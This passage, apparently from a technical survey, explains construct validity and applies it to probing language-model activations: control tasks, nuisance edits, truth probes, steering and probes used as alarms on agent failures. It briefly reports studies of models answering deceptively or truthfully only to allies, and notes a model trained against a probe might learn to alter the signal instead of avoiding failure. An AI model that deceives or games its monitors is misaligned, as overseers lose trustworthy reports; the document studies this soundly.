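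Helmholtz's evidence came from the way nerves respond. Light, an electric current and a blow to the eyeball all make a person see light, because all of them excite the optic nerve. The same vibrations cause a sensation of light in the eye and of warmth on the skin. Sensations can still reveal regularities in the world. If a certain berry forms red pigment and sugar together as it ripens, people will find that the red ones taste sweet, although neither sensation resembles the chemical that causes it.

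By his rule, different signs under the same conditions must have different causes, but a single sign can have several possible causes. For example, red light mixed with green-blue looks white, and so does yellow mixed with ultramarine. Inferring a cause from a sign therefore requires knowing what else could have produced the sign.

The length of a mercury column is a sign of temperature in Helmholtz's sense, though some philosophers would say it also resembles temperature in a weak sense. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant describes accounts on which one thing represents another by copying it in relevant respects, and shared structure counts as a similarity. Longer columns go with higher temperatures, so the two share an order. Other accounts require no similarity, only norms for how people should use the representation. On either view, someone reading the column needs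 to know how much of temperature's structure it preserves.

People came to trust thermometers without a better instrument to check them against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain that the only standard at first was touch. The mercury column rose with felt warmth, and observers agreed on its length. Thermometers also revealed regularities that touch had missed. For example, samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading. Eventually a theory of unseen moving particles explained why heat expands mercury. By then, a mismatch with touch was no reason to doubt the thermometer. An interpretation of an AI model could likewise be checked at first against a poor standard, such as the model's own reports, and become more trustworthy than that standard.

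### Signs and samples

Psychologists can treat a test response as a sample of behaviour or as a sign of a trait. An applicant for a typing job who types a letter provides a sample of the behaviour the employer wants to predict. If she fills in a questionnaire about conscientiousness, her answers are a sign of a trait that is supposed to affect her work. Cronbach and Meehl credit this distinction to Florence Goodenough. In 1968, Paul Wernimont and John Campbell used it to argue that employers should rely more on samples and less on signs.

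The questions sampled for a test have to represent the tasks its score is meant to predict. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a language model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Researchers can find and correct this sampling flaw without assuming anything about the model's internal states.

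Treating a response as a sign involves two inferences, from the response to a trait and from the trait to other behaviour. This is riskier than treating it as a sample, but it allows predictions about situations unlike the test. If the route-planning assistant recommends a detour in a trial, that is a sample of what it will tell drivers. If the recommendation is also a sign that the assistant believes the bridge is closed, we can predict that it would advise a pedestrian not to walk across. If the assistant only wanted to save drivers the toll, it would still recommend the detour to them, but it would not advise the pedestrian against crossing.

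### Validity as a network and validity as a cause

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a state that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate it with an imaginary test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) This correlation shows that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, because the students who sweat most might simply be the most ambitious.

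Further findings can help decide between these explanations. In the example, the scores correlate 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fellow students, 0.55 with how badly a painful electric shock disrupts thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They barely correlate with social class, career aims or values, which counts against ambition as the explanation. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that links anxiety to such observations, and to other unobserved attributes, a nomological network. The attribute gets its meaning from its place in the network, and the test gains support when the network's predictions succeed. If a prediction fails, either the test or the network may be at fault.

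On this account validity is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, but a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in its scores is unrelated to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, 0.60² = 36% is a lower bound on the share that reflects creativity, so that share lies between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl call the lower bound tentative because the test and the laboratory problem might share some irrelevant ability.

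Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, replaced the network with two conditions. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. They concluded that validity research should examine how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

The two accounts can disagree when a reading predicts behaviour well but the state it is supposed to indicate doesn't exist. A hundred of Block's conversation machines could each hold a tape of the replies that a different person would give. Their scores on an anxiety questionnaire would differ and would predict which machines express worry or ask for reassurance in later conversations, even though each machine contains only a tape and a search procedure.

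Cronbach and Meehl's verdict depends on what the network includes. If it links only different kinds of conversation, its predictions succeed and the anxiety interpretation gains support, because Cronbach and Meehl allow a construct to be little more than a summary of behaviours that go together. If the network also predicts sweating palms, or includes a claim about how an anxious system produces its replies, the machines don't fit it. Borsboom and colleagues would deny that the questionnaire measures anxiety in the machines, however high the correlations. At most it measures something about the tapes, or about the people the programmers imitated.

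Someone choosing a machine to answer a helpline could use the scores whichever account is right. The disagreement matters more to someone who wants to stop a machine's fretting by making it less anxious, because the machine has no anxiety to reduce.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers the network account for language models. He thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving as reasoners do. Research on mechanisms might clarify this, but he notes that such research has mostly explained narrow behaviours, such as addition. He argues that a causal structure, if one exists, will produce systematic correlations, and that even if none exists, agreement between theory and data partly justifies describing models in psychological terms.

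That is a reasonable defence of saying that one model reasons better than another, when the claim is about patterns in their behaviour, but it does not show that a particular state inside the model produced the pattern. Freiesleben points out that researchers can give the same model far more tests than a person would sit through, which makes richer networks possible. But those tests only add more correlations between outputs, and the hundred machines could satisfy those too.

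A causal relation can also hold between test-takers without holding within any one of them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that evidence about differences between people does not support causal conclusions about a single person, which require a model of the processes in that person. For example, even if more cautious language models score higher on a caution questionnaire, one model's score may not rise when that model becomes more cautious from one conversation to the next. An interpretation of an internal state is usually a claim about how one model changes, so the evidence has to come from changes within that model.

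### Convergent and discriminant evidence

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two attributes, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same attribute. Discriminant evidence shows that a score does not change with a different attribute when the intended one is held fixed. It appears in a table of correlations as low values between measures of different attributes.

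Suppose researchers want to measure a language model's uncertainty about its answers and its reluctance to do a task. They measure each state in two ways. In the first, the model rates the state from 0 to 10. In the second, the model can spend points to have an answer checked, which is meant to indicate uncertainty, or to skip the task, which is meant to indicate reluctance. The researchers collect all four scores on several hundred prompts. The table shows two invented sets of results.

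| Scores compared | In common | Invented result A | Invented result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty rating and points spent on checking | State | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Reluctance rating and points spent on skipping | State | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Uncertainty rating and reluctance rating | Method | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Points spent on checking and points spent on skipping | Method | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Uncertainty rating and points spent on skipping | Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
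| Reluctance rating and points spent on checking | Neither | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Result A supports both readings, because the two measures of each state correlate strongly with each other and only weakly with the measures of the other state. In result B, scores correlate only when they come from the same method. Perhaps some prompts lead the model to give high numbers whatever the question, and others lead it to spend freely. A researcher who had collected only the ratings would see a correlation of 0.75 and might conclude that reluctant models are uncertain, even though the correlation came from the rating scale.

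Even result A is not conclusive. Long prompts might raise both the uncertainty rating and the number of points spent on checking without making the model any less certain. To test this, researchers would have to vary prompt length while keeping the question equally difficult. Each such comparison rules out only the alternative explanation it was designed to test. Tests of probes, the classifiers that read properties from a model's activations, need the same kind of comparison, as do experiments that manipulate whether a model thinks it is being evaluated.

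*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a real case of a shared cause. Researchers had applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain many correlated scores, to language models' results on sets of test questions. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so the main factor mostly reflected size. Cronbach and Meehl had warned of a similar problem in schools, where an intelligence question would be suspect if it correlated 0.95 with age. Kearns's statistical model lets size influence abilities and abilities influence scores, and it allows for measurement error. It fitted the data better than the usual factor analysis, removed the dominant factor, and predicted results on unfamiliar tests more accurately than a method based on size and performance trends.

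### Direction and calibration

A valid sign can be merely directional, meaning that its score s rises whenever the state x rises. An unmarked mercury column, for example, shows which of two rooms is warmer but not how warm either is. A sign is calibrated if we also know the rule s = f(x) well enough to work out x from s.

Calibrating a thermometer requires cases in which the temperature is already known. Suppose the column is 40 mm long in melting ice and 240 mm long in boiling water, at 0 °C and 100 °C. If it lengthens evenly between them, a length of 90 mm means

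100 × (90 − 40) / (240 − 40) = 25 °C.

Such fixed points are hard to find for a language model's beliefs. Researchers could tell the model that 25 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, but they would be assuming, perhaps wrongly, that it then gives probability 0.25 to drawing a red one. A scale fixed this way may also not hold for beliefs about other subjects, such as bridges. Without fixed points, researchers could tell from a score that a model had become more confident, but not that its credence was 0.8, which is the kind of entry Chalmers imagines in a thought log.

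Forecasters use "calibrated" differently. They call a source calibrated if events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. This test compares the source's statements with the world, not with an internal state. A model could pass it by learning which numbers usually go with which questions, even if no state inside it corresponded to the probabilities it stated.

Calibration holds only over a certain range. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water. The thermometer covers only about 95 to 107 °F, so it gives the same maximum reading every time, and that reading provides little information about the water. Similarly, a personality questionnaire given to a language model might produce stable scores because of the questionnaire's limits rather than anything in the model.

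### Human constructs and language models

Researchers who test language models have only partly adopted these standards. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks (sets of test questions) from conferences held between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of the definitions were contested. About 53% offered evidence of construct validity, though this evidence could be as little as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The reviewers' judgements are somewhat uncertain, because pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles reviewed twice.

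Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* finds that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendation to quantify construct validity with a network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. A questionnaire designed for people may therefore have little established validity even before anyone gives it to a language model.

Freiesleben proposes that researchers specify a network of expected relations between abilities before writing any benchmark questions. For reasoning, he starts from an established theory of human abilities. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores but be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the results don't fit, he would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature.

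Lin doubts that researchers can start from human attributes at all. A model might agree with "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes a persisting self, experience of time and a body that threats can harm, and no one has established that current models have any of these. Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a statistical pattern in a model's output that researchers mistake for a psychological phenomenon. In one study he cites, GPT models seemed to have human-like moral preferences, but many of these reversed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Other models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. The groupings of traits found in people also fit models' answers to personality questionnaires poorly.

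Some of these failures could come from unreliable measures rather than the absence of a trait. A measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most √0.40 ≈ 0.63 with another measure. Lin also reports better results from methods designed for language models. One method used models' associations with 5,000 neutral words to measure whether they lean towards positive or negative sentiment, and its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote.

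Lin's objection is a problem for Freiesleben's advice to blame the benchmark first. Some studies have found models that do very well on reasoning but badly on working memory. A researcher who kept revising the benchmarks until the two sets of scores agreed might never discover that reasoning in these models does not depend on memory as it does in people. Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may differ from the human one, but a researcher cannot tell from the correlations when to change the network instead.

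Lin recommends that researchers develop computational analogues, which keep a construct's theoretical role without assuming a human mechanism. His example for anxiety is a pattern of hesitation, negative language and expressions of uncertainty. This pattern describes the output, so it would not meet the causal account's requirement that an internal state cause the scores. His analogue of introspection does refer to internal states, because it requires a system to monitor its own activations and report them accurately.

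### What a valid sign leaves open

A reading is a sign of an internal state only if the state exists, varies between cases, and causes the reading to vary with it. The reading must also stay the same when only another property that could explain it changes. The claim must include the range and conditions over which this holds, and a claim about amounts also needs fixed reference points. Agreement with another method supports the claim only if the two methods don't share a source of error.

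A lamp that lights after an odd number of ones can meet these conditions on both the flag machine and the counting machine, so an observer cannot tell from the lamp which machine is lighting it. People likewise used thermometers before they had a theory of heat. The causal account requires only that the state affect the reading, so even a state that the system never uses, like the spare counter, can have a valid sign.

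## Probes: decoding a concept from activations

Researchers usually have to build their own indicator of a language model's internal state, most commonly by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. This work flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers tested whether they could extract properties such as grammatical categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations, and they found many that they could.

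People have taken a probe's accuracy to show four different things: that the activations contain the information, that the probe's score measures the intended concept, that the model uses the information, and that the model believes it. Each claim needs its own checks.

### From labelled inputs to a score

Suppose researchers want to decode from the route-planning assistant whether a traffic message says that a bridge is closed. They collect 2,000 messages and label each one "closed" or "open". They run the model on every message without changing its weights, and store the activation h from one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b to give each activation a score:

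s(h) = w·h + b.

The product w·h is the sum of the activation's numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The probe predicts "closed" if the score is positive and "open" if it is negative. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the activation (2, 1) scores 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the probe predicts "closed". The activation (0.5, 1) scores 0.75 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.75, so it predicts "open".

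There are several ways to choose w. The simplest is to subtract the average activation for "open" messages from the average for "closed" ones. Logistic regression adjusts w until the scores, converted into probabilities, fit the labels as well as possible.

The researchers then score messages they did not use for fitting. Decodability is the accuracy of these predictions. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every positive example outranks every negative one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

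### Whether the information is present

A powerful enough probe can compute a property that the model never computed. Suppose an activation stores only the three bits that the parity machines receive. No weighted sum of the bits separates the strings with an odd number of ones from the rest. But a probe with a hidden layer could compute the parity itself, by combining the bits as XOR units do, and classify every string correctly. This is one reason researchers favour linear probes.

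Even a linear probe can memorise. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy might come from memorising. Suppose the real task is to predict each word's part of speech. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. "Bridge" might always have label 2 and "closed" always label 7. Because the labels mean nothing, a probe can do well only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined

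selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with 97% accuracy on parts of speech and 92% on the control task would have a selectivity of 5 points, so it could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. A probe with 96% and 70% would have a selectivity of 26 points, so it would be better evidence about the activations despite being slightly less accurate. Hewitt and Liang found a similar trade-off between layers of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately, but probes on the second were substantially more selective.

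A control task does not test whether the model computed the information or received it in an equally accessible form in its input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a condition that excludes the second case. When a linear probe can decode some aspect of the world from a network's activations, they count it as learned only if no linear function of the input gives the same result. They point out that tables of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography and social relations. A network that receives such tables as input could pass the information on without having learned it.

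For language models, the simplest version of this check is a classifier given only the text. *Before the Choice* (2026) compared a probe with a similar baseline in experiments that tried to decode information about the option a model was not going to choose. The baseline used seven features of the input text and the model's observed choice, but no activations. On a strict paired test, it scored 0.195 and the probe scored 0.020, so the text and the choice contained cues that the probe had failed to extract.

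A follow-up found that the design had made the probe insensitive to which label was which, so that failure did not show that the information was absent from the activations. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as giving an upper bound on the relevant information that a model could use. This is true only if the probe finds everything that later layers could, and a linear probe may not. A probe that does no better than guessing does not support the claim that information is present. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports probes on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. With six possible answers, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.167. Probe accuracy rose steadily with training in the model with 1.4 billion weights. In the two smallest models tested, it showed no reliable rise and ended at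 or below the guessing rate, so the paper does not claim reliable decoding at those sizes.

### Whether the score measures the concept

A probe can rank every example correctly even though its score partly measures another attribute. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) calls this attribute a nuisance if it is distinct from the target but may be correlated with it. The table compares two scores that a probe might produce for restaurant reviews. The target, T, is 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it. The nuisance, N, is defined the same way for the food.

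| Review | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 1 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review that praises the service above every review that criticises it, so both have an AUROC of 1. If someone rewrites only the sentence about the food, the first score stays the same, but the second changes by half the distance between good and bad service. Any weight on N between 0 and 1 would also give an AUROC of 1. Accuracy therefore cannot provide discriminant evidence, which is part of the case for a score's construct validity.

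Klein tested how much this matters in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model and each of four pairs of target and nuisance, he fitted 70 standard linear probes, using seven layers and several fitting methods. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training texts. He then measured how much each probe's score changed when an edit changed only the nuisance, as a fraction of the average gap between the two target classes. People wrote the edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model generated the others. Klein used two language models to check whether each edit left the target unchanged. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, barely changed the scores.

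The next table shows the range of nuisance sensitivity among probes that were statistically equivalent in AUROC to the best one.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Biographies (BiasBios) | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
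| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First-person words | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

For some of the restaurant probes, changing only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score most of the way from one class to the other. Choosing the most accurate probe did not solve this problem, because the rank correlation between accuracy and nuisance sensitivity among competitive probes ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting. Checking that the score responded to the target did not help either, because every restaurant probe with near-best accuracy responded about as strongly as it should to edits that changed the service.

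Most of the problem came from the training data. First-person words are unrelated to sentiment in ordinary Amazon reviews, but when Klein selected training reviews in which they were correlated, the probes relied on first-person words at least as much as on negation, which naturally accompanies complaints. When he trained on texts where target and nuisance were uncorrelated, the net effect mostly disappeared in the biographies and the Amazon reviews. Some remained on the restaurant reviews, from 0.02 to 0.28 with Qwen. He also tried removing the directions associated with the nuisance before fitting, and choosing among probes by their accuracy on examples where target and nuisance disagreed. Together these lowered nuisance sensitivity in every setting and reduced AUROC by an average of at most 0.007.

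The study has limits. The two judging models agreed only poorly to moderately, and in a further check, two other models rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as having changed the meaning or broken the text. Klein also examined only the nuisances he had named. He says his measures concern what a score tracks in text, not what the model computes with it.

That leaves open whether the probe or the model makes a score move with the nuisance. In the restaurant reviews, the directions for food and service were closely aligned in the activations. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) finds a similar alignment between the directions for an argument's validity and its conclusion's plausibility. Ten language models judged validity without first reasoning in writing, and plausibility biased all of them to some degree. Pushing the activations in the plausibility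 direction also biased judgements of validity. A validity probe whose score moved with plausibility might therefore accurately reflect a state in which the model itself mixes the two. Researchers could investigate this by making the same edit and checking whether the model's own verdict moved with the score.

### Whether the model uses the information

The direct way to test use is to remove the information and see whether the model gets worse at its task. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues called this amnesic probing. After fitting a probe, they removed from each activation the part that lay along the probe's weights:

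h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

Every activation then has w·h′ = 0, so the probe gives them all the same score. Another direction may still carry the property, so they fitted a new probe to the altered activations, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing. They then ran the rest of the language model, BERT, on the altered activations and measured how much worse it became at predicting missing words. They also removed the same number of random directions to measure how much damage any removal would do. A probe's accuracy in decoding a property was a poor predictor of how much the model depended on that property.

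Removing a concept from a model's activations can give misleading results if some of the information remains, or if other information is removed with it. If researchers delete everything that correlates with "closed" and the assistant starts giving bad directions, this may be because the deletion also removed its representation of roadworks.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's 2023 conditions for representation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapted, require that activations carry information about a concept, that the model use that information, and that the activations be able to misrepresent the concept. The third condition separates representation from mere correlation. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from a smoke machine does not misrepresent anything. When a representation is wrong, a system that relies on it will go wrong in a corresponding way.

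A researcher can test for this by giving an activation the score of a different input. To change the score from s to s*, the researcher adds ((s* − s) / w·w) w to the activation. In the earlier example, the activation (0.5, 1) had a score of −0.75, meaning "open". Raising the score to 1.5 requires adding about 0.69w, which gives roughly (1.54, 0.31). If the assistant now sends drivers on a detour even though the message says the bridge is open, the edited activation misrepresents the message. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes a similar experiment on BERT, in which researchers used a method called AlterRep to change the model's encoding of whether a word was inside a relative clause. The results suggested that BERT uses the boundaries of such clauses to choose between singular and plural verbs, as English grammar requires.

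### The Othello board

Researchers studying Othello-GPT, the network trained only on lists of moves, applied most of these checks. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to predict whether that square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but probes with a hidden layer were wrong less than 2% of the time when they used activations from the network's best layer.

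A probe with a hidden layer might have computed the board from the moves itself. As a control, the same kind of probe was trained on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and it was wrong about a quarter of the time. Both networks received the same moves, so the lower error on the trained network came from what that network had learned to do with them.

They then adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different disc on one square, and let the network continue. Its predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. This also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network cannot have memorised the right moves for them. Othello-GPT therefore met Harding's condition of possible misrepresentation, since its predictions were wrong for the game it had been given but right for the edited board.

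The relative encoding that Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 explains why linear probes failed with the labels "black" and "white" but worked with "mine" and "theirs". Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc belongs to the player to move when c × t = 1. If the activations encode this product and the turn, a probe has to multiply the two to recover the colour, which no weighted sum can do. The nonlinear probe's hidden layer could do the multiplication. The linear probes' failure in 2022 therefore did not show that the network lacked a linear representation of the board.

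### When reading succeeds and steering fails

Later experiments have often been less successful at changing what a model does. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) examined six Pythia models at eight points in training on four kinds of task. A linear probe could decode the relevant variable almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. Steering, or adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations, had no meaningful effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. This gap between decoding and steering persisted in larger models.

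*Representation Without Control* (2026) found the same mismatch in Gemma. The experiment concerned the realisation effect, in which people take different risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. A probe could read the relevant condition from the activations, but steering did not control the model's choices. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports a more mixed result for small networks trained on strings of balanced brackets. Probes could decode each bracket's nesting depth, the distance between brackets, and which bracket had to close next, but interventions showed that these signals had different causal roles.

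Steering along a probe's direction can fail even when the model uses the information, because the direction from which a probe reads best need not be the one that later layers use. Suppose that two numbers in an activation both rise when a bridge is closed, but later layers use only the first. A probe might put nearly all its weight on the second because it is less noisy, and steering along the probe's weights would then do almost nothing. A null result is evidence against the use of that direction, at the strengths tested, but not against all use of the information.

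### Information that behaviour does not follow

Sometimes a probe is much more accurate than the model's own answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, was asked whether a sentence was valid given a premise. It answered "yes" on all 1,200 trials, which was correct on exactly half of them. A probe on its activations was 89.8% accurate on the same trials, even though the researchers had trained the probe on other sentence structures.

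Changing the order of the options left every answer as "yes", so the model's behaviour was not just a quirk of the answer format. The probe also relied on more than the wording. In some trials the wrong sentence used the same words as the right one with the roles swapped, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". On these trials the probe reached 0.915, while a classifier given the sentence without the premise fell to 0.592.

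A model that gives the wrong answer may still carry the right information in its output probabilities, so the error doesn't show that the information had no effect on the output. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for valid sentences and 0.6 for invalid ones. It will always answer "yes", but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 would make every answer right. A probe should therefore be compared with the model's output probabilities, not only its chosen words. Klein cites a 2026 study of logical validity by Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, among other work, for the general point that a probe can be accurate without reflecting what the model uses.

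*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) distinguishes between a model misjudging an input and a model judging it correctly but expressing the judgement wrongly. The two errors need different repairs. The paper finds that a judgement can stay readable even when the verdict changes, but also that the required answer format can disrupt an ordinary probe. A probe may therefore fail after a change of format because the judgement is expressed differently, even if the judgement itself is the same. The results cover yes-or-no judgements in models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and the paper does not claim to have found the mechanism that separates judging from answering.

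### Truth probes and belief

A probe trained on true and false statements seems to offer the most direct evidence of what a model believes. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find truth without any labels. They presented each statement to a model in an affirmed and a denied version, and trained a probe to turn the activations into probabilities p₁ and p₂ that minimise

(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)².

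The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The other term is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Truth meets both conditions, but so does any other property that holds of exactly one member of each pair, such as "most people would accept this". Levinstein and Herrmann raised this kind of objection in 2024.

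Work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues later that year explains how truth probes trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones, as Levinstein and Herrmann had found. They found that a statement's activation is approximately

h ≈ μ + τg + τpq,

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, μ is an average, and g and q are two directions. Among affirmative statements, truth always moves the activation along g + q, so a probe trained only on these will tend to use that direction. Among negated statements, truth moves the activation along g − q. The part of the probe's score that depends on truth is then

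τ(g + q)·(g − q) = τ(|g|² − |q|²).

If g and q are equally long, the score can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If q is longer, false negated statements score higher than true ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets a probe find the general direction g, and this made truth probes much more robust.

Properties other than negation can also coincide with truth in the training data. If a model answers every training question honestly, a probe cannot distinguish "this is true" from "this is what the model is about to say". *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines models whose truthfulness depends on whether they are dealing with an ally or a rival. At one layer, a probe trained only on ally conversations failed completely with rivals, whereas one trained on both kinds recovered the truth perfectly. The information was present in both cases, but the ally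 conversations alone were not enough to identify it. The paper adds that perfect decoding does not show that the model uses the information. Small pushes along the better probe's direction had no detectable effect in two sets of conditions.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the parts of a truth probe that affect answers. They applied the probe of Bürger and colleagues to Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split each activation into features, then ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly in both flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked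 highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%, so the order was the same but the gap between the first two was much smaller.

On 800 statements, removing 16 of the shared features flipped 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues expected this, because on their account these features carry evidence that a statement is true. But features that made the model more likely to output the word "True" would produce the same pattern. The experiment therefore shows that the features affect the answer, but not that they represent truth. One way to separate these explanations would be to have the model signal truth with some other word.

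Most of these studies use short factual statements that researchers have written or compiled. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues argue in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that such datasets are often unrealistic, which limits what they show about text that a model writes itself. Attributing a belief to the model requires more. The state would have to meet standards such as coherence and use by the model, and follow the model's evidence even when that evidence conflicts with popular opinion or with what the model is about to say. A truth probe that works on a list of cities and countries has passed few of these tests.

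### Probes as alarms

A probe used only to give warnings can meet a much weaker standard. Suppose an operator wants to know when an AI agent's last action has failed, so that a person can check it. The probe's score only has to predict failure in the conditions where the operator will use it, and do so better than simpler methods. It doesn't have to measure a concept of failure, and the agent doesn't have to use the information the probe detects.

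*Claim Laundering* (2026) tests this use on models that decide whether an agent's step has taken effect. On phone tasks, linear probes predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79, which was 0.16 to 0.24 higher than that of the model's own score. This held for apps left out of training. A classifier that saw only the screen's text reached 0.59, so reading the activations improved prediction. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the probes scored perfectly, but the researchers warn that obvious cues in the text may explain this. An operator there might get the same warnings from a text classifier without access to activations.

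An operator cannot work out from AUROC alone how many alarms will be false, because that also depends on how often steps fail. Suppose a probe catches 90% of failures and raises an alarm on 5% of successful steps. If 10 steps in 10,000 fail, it will catch 9 failures and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real, too few for it to be useful. If 1,000 steps in 10,000 fail, the same probe will catch 900 failures and raise 450 false alarms, so two thirds of its alarms will be real, which is enough to make it useful.

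An alarm that relies on a nuisance variable, such as the length of a screen description, works only as long as that variable accompanies the failure. If an app is redesigned so that failures no longer produce longer descriptions, the alarm will stop working even though the model hasn't changed. Training the model to keep the alarm silent could have the same effect, because the model might learn to change the signal rather than avoid the failure. Operators therefore have to keep checking the alarm against real outcomes.

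Accurate prediction is also not enough when the errors fall on particular people. Klein's occupation probes were almost perfectly accurate, yet changing only the gender in a biography moved some scores by up to 42% of the gap between surgeon and nurse. If an employer used such a probe to flag applicants who scored below a threshold, two people with the same career could get different results because one was a woman, and the probe's overall accuracy would not reveal the difference.

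## Feature attributions: scoring the inputs behind an output

An employer whose screening model rejects an applicant may want to know which words in the application were responsible. A feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output. Madsen and colleagues imagine that the word "Woman", in "Member of Woman's Chess Club", turns out to be important for a hiring recommendation. The employer would then have found a possible bias they hadn't thought to test for, whereas a probe detects only a concept someone chose in advance.

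An attribution method takes a model f that outputs a single number, such as the probability of rejection, and an input x made of features x₁ to x_d, which might be table columns, pixels or tokens. Most methods also need a baseline x′, a second input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or an empty text. The method returns one score per feature, φ₁ to φ_d, and these scores apply only to x.

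### Gradients, paths and orderings

The simplest score is the gradient,

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ,

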